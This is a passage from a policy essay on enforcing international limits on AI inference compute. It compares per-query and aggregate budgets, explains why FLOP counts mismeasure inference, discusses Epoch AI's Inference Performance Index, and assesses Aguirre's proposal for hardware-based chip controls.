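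Even a perfect chip meter would count operations without showing who requested them, so inspectors would also need the provider's records. The large providers already log the tokens used for each request, and they could report totals for each account without handing over the text. An inspector could check those totals against the chip meter to see whether the provider had left anything out. But an account may not correspond to one person, and on privately owned chips there may be no provider to ask. A per-query limit can't work without knowing whose tasks used the compute, whereas an aggregate budget doesn't need that information.

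### Why FLOP are a poor measure of inference

Inspectors can learn a good deal about training by counting operations, because the chips spend most of their time calculating. The count is much less informative about inference, where memory and the connections between chips often limit speed.

The example model fits on two H100s, which together can read about 6.7 trillion bytes a second from their memory. To write one token, they have to read all 100 gigabytes of parameters, so a single conversation gets at most 67 tokens a second. That takes 1.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s, less than 1% of the chips' nominal speed. If the chips serve 60 short conversations together, each reading of the parameters produces 60 tokens, and utilisation rises to 40%. The stored histories of long conversations reduce utilisation again.

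The two chips are fully occupied in all of these cases, but the number of operations varies by a factor of 60. An inspector who sees a low count can't easily tell whether the chips were waiting for memory or the company left work out of its report.

In November 2026, Epoch AI introduced an alternative, the Inference Performance Index, which includes memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP/s (Li 2026, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*). The agent capacity figures in the earlier discussion of budgets come from this index. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* reports that by mid-2026, Nvidia's Blackwell chips supplied half of the world's nominal AI computing speed but about 73% of its capacity for running agents. For each unit of nominal speed, a Blackwell chip could therefore serve about 2.7 times as many agents as the average of other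 chips.

A GB300, one of the Blackwell chips, performs about 2.5 times as many 16-bit operations a second as an H100, so an owner could keep six without exceeding the threshold of 16 H100-equivalents by that measure. On the index, one GB300 has the agent capacity of eight H200s, so six have the capacity of 48. A threshold that keeps unmonitored training equally slow on either kind of chip would therefore allow much more unmonitored inference on the newer one. Governments that wanted to limit inference would do better to set a separate threshold in units of inference capacity.

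A treaty couldn't simply adopt Epoch AI's index, though. The index assumes agents with very long histories, and a chip that serves them well may do less well at short conversations. It also leaves out software quality. Another problem, raised in the forum post *the case for more fine grained tracking of compute for ai*, is that some specialised chips, such as FuriosaAI's RNGD, perform a different kind of basic operation from a standard graphics chip, so one FLOP does a different amount of useful work on each. A regulator would need to update a table of chip types regularly, and manufacturers would argue over the entries.

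### Could a few chip companies enforce both limits?

Aguirre is more optimistic, arguing in *Keep the Future Human* that governments can enforce limits on running AI as well as on training it, because only a few companies can design advanced AI chips, make them or supply the machinery for making them. Governments could require those companies to build controls into the hardware. In his example, large clusters would need regular permission from a remote authority to continue computing, and owners would report the total computation their hardware performed. The same equipment would then enforce both limits without anyone monitoring millions of users.

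People already own millions of chips without such controls, but this problem would shrink quickly because the stock is growing fast. If total nominal speed continues to grow 2.6-fold a year, as it did up to mid-2026, and every new chip has the controls, older chips will make up 38% of the total after one year and 15% after two. Measured by agent capacity, which Li found was growing 4.6-fold a year, their share would fall to 22% and then 5%, so new chips would come to dominate inference even sooner than training.

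But a small share of a large total can still be a lot of compute. At 30% utilisation, the 15 million H100-equivalents that existed in January 2026 could complete 140,000 training runs a year, each using 10^24 FLOP. Governments would have to bring most of the older chips into monitored buildings and attach external meters. A country planning to cheat would also try hardest to keep those chips out of the registry. Growth could slow as well, which would keep old chips important for longer.

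Open-weight models are harder to control, because control over chip supply cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded. A meter in the hardware would still count operations whichever model was running, so it could restrain a company that used an open model on a huge cluster. But a cluster of just under 1,000 H100s would stay below Aguirre's threshold for closer checks. It could run the example model at almost 500,000 tokens a second, enough to use up one of AISI's largest token budgets for hacking about every 100 seconds.

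Governments could lower that threshold, but they would then have to control chips in universities, hospitals and small firms, where most of the computing is harmless and the owners have no security staff. Eventually the rule would reach ordinary computers, which come from many more companies than Aguirre has in mind. China also has its own chip industry and can use it to get around controls that depend on American suppliers, so the plan needs China's agreement.

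Aguirre's argument therefore works well for his own speed limit, because a system would need about 100,000 H100s to reach it, and reasonably well for an aggregate budget. It works poorly for a limit on single queries, because someone with a downloaded model and two chips could break it.
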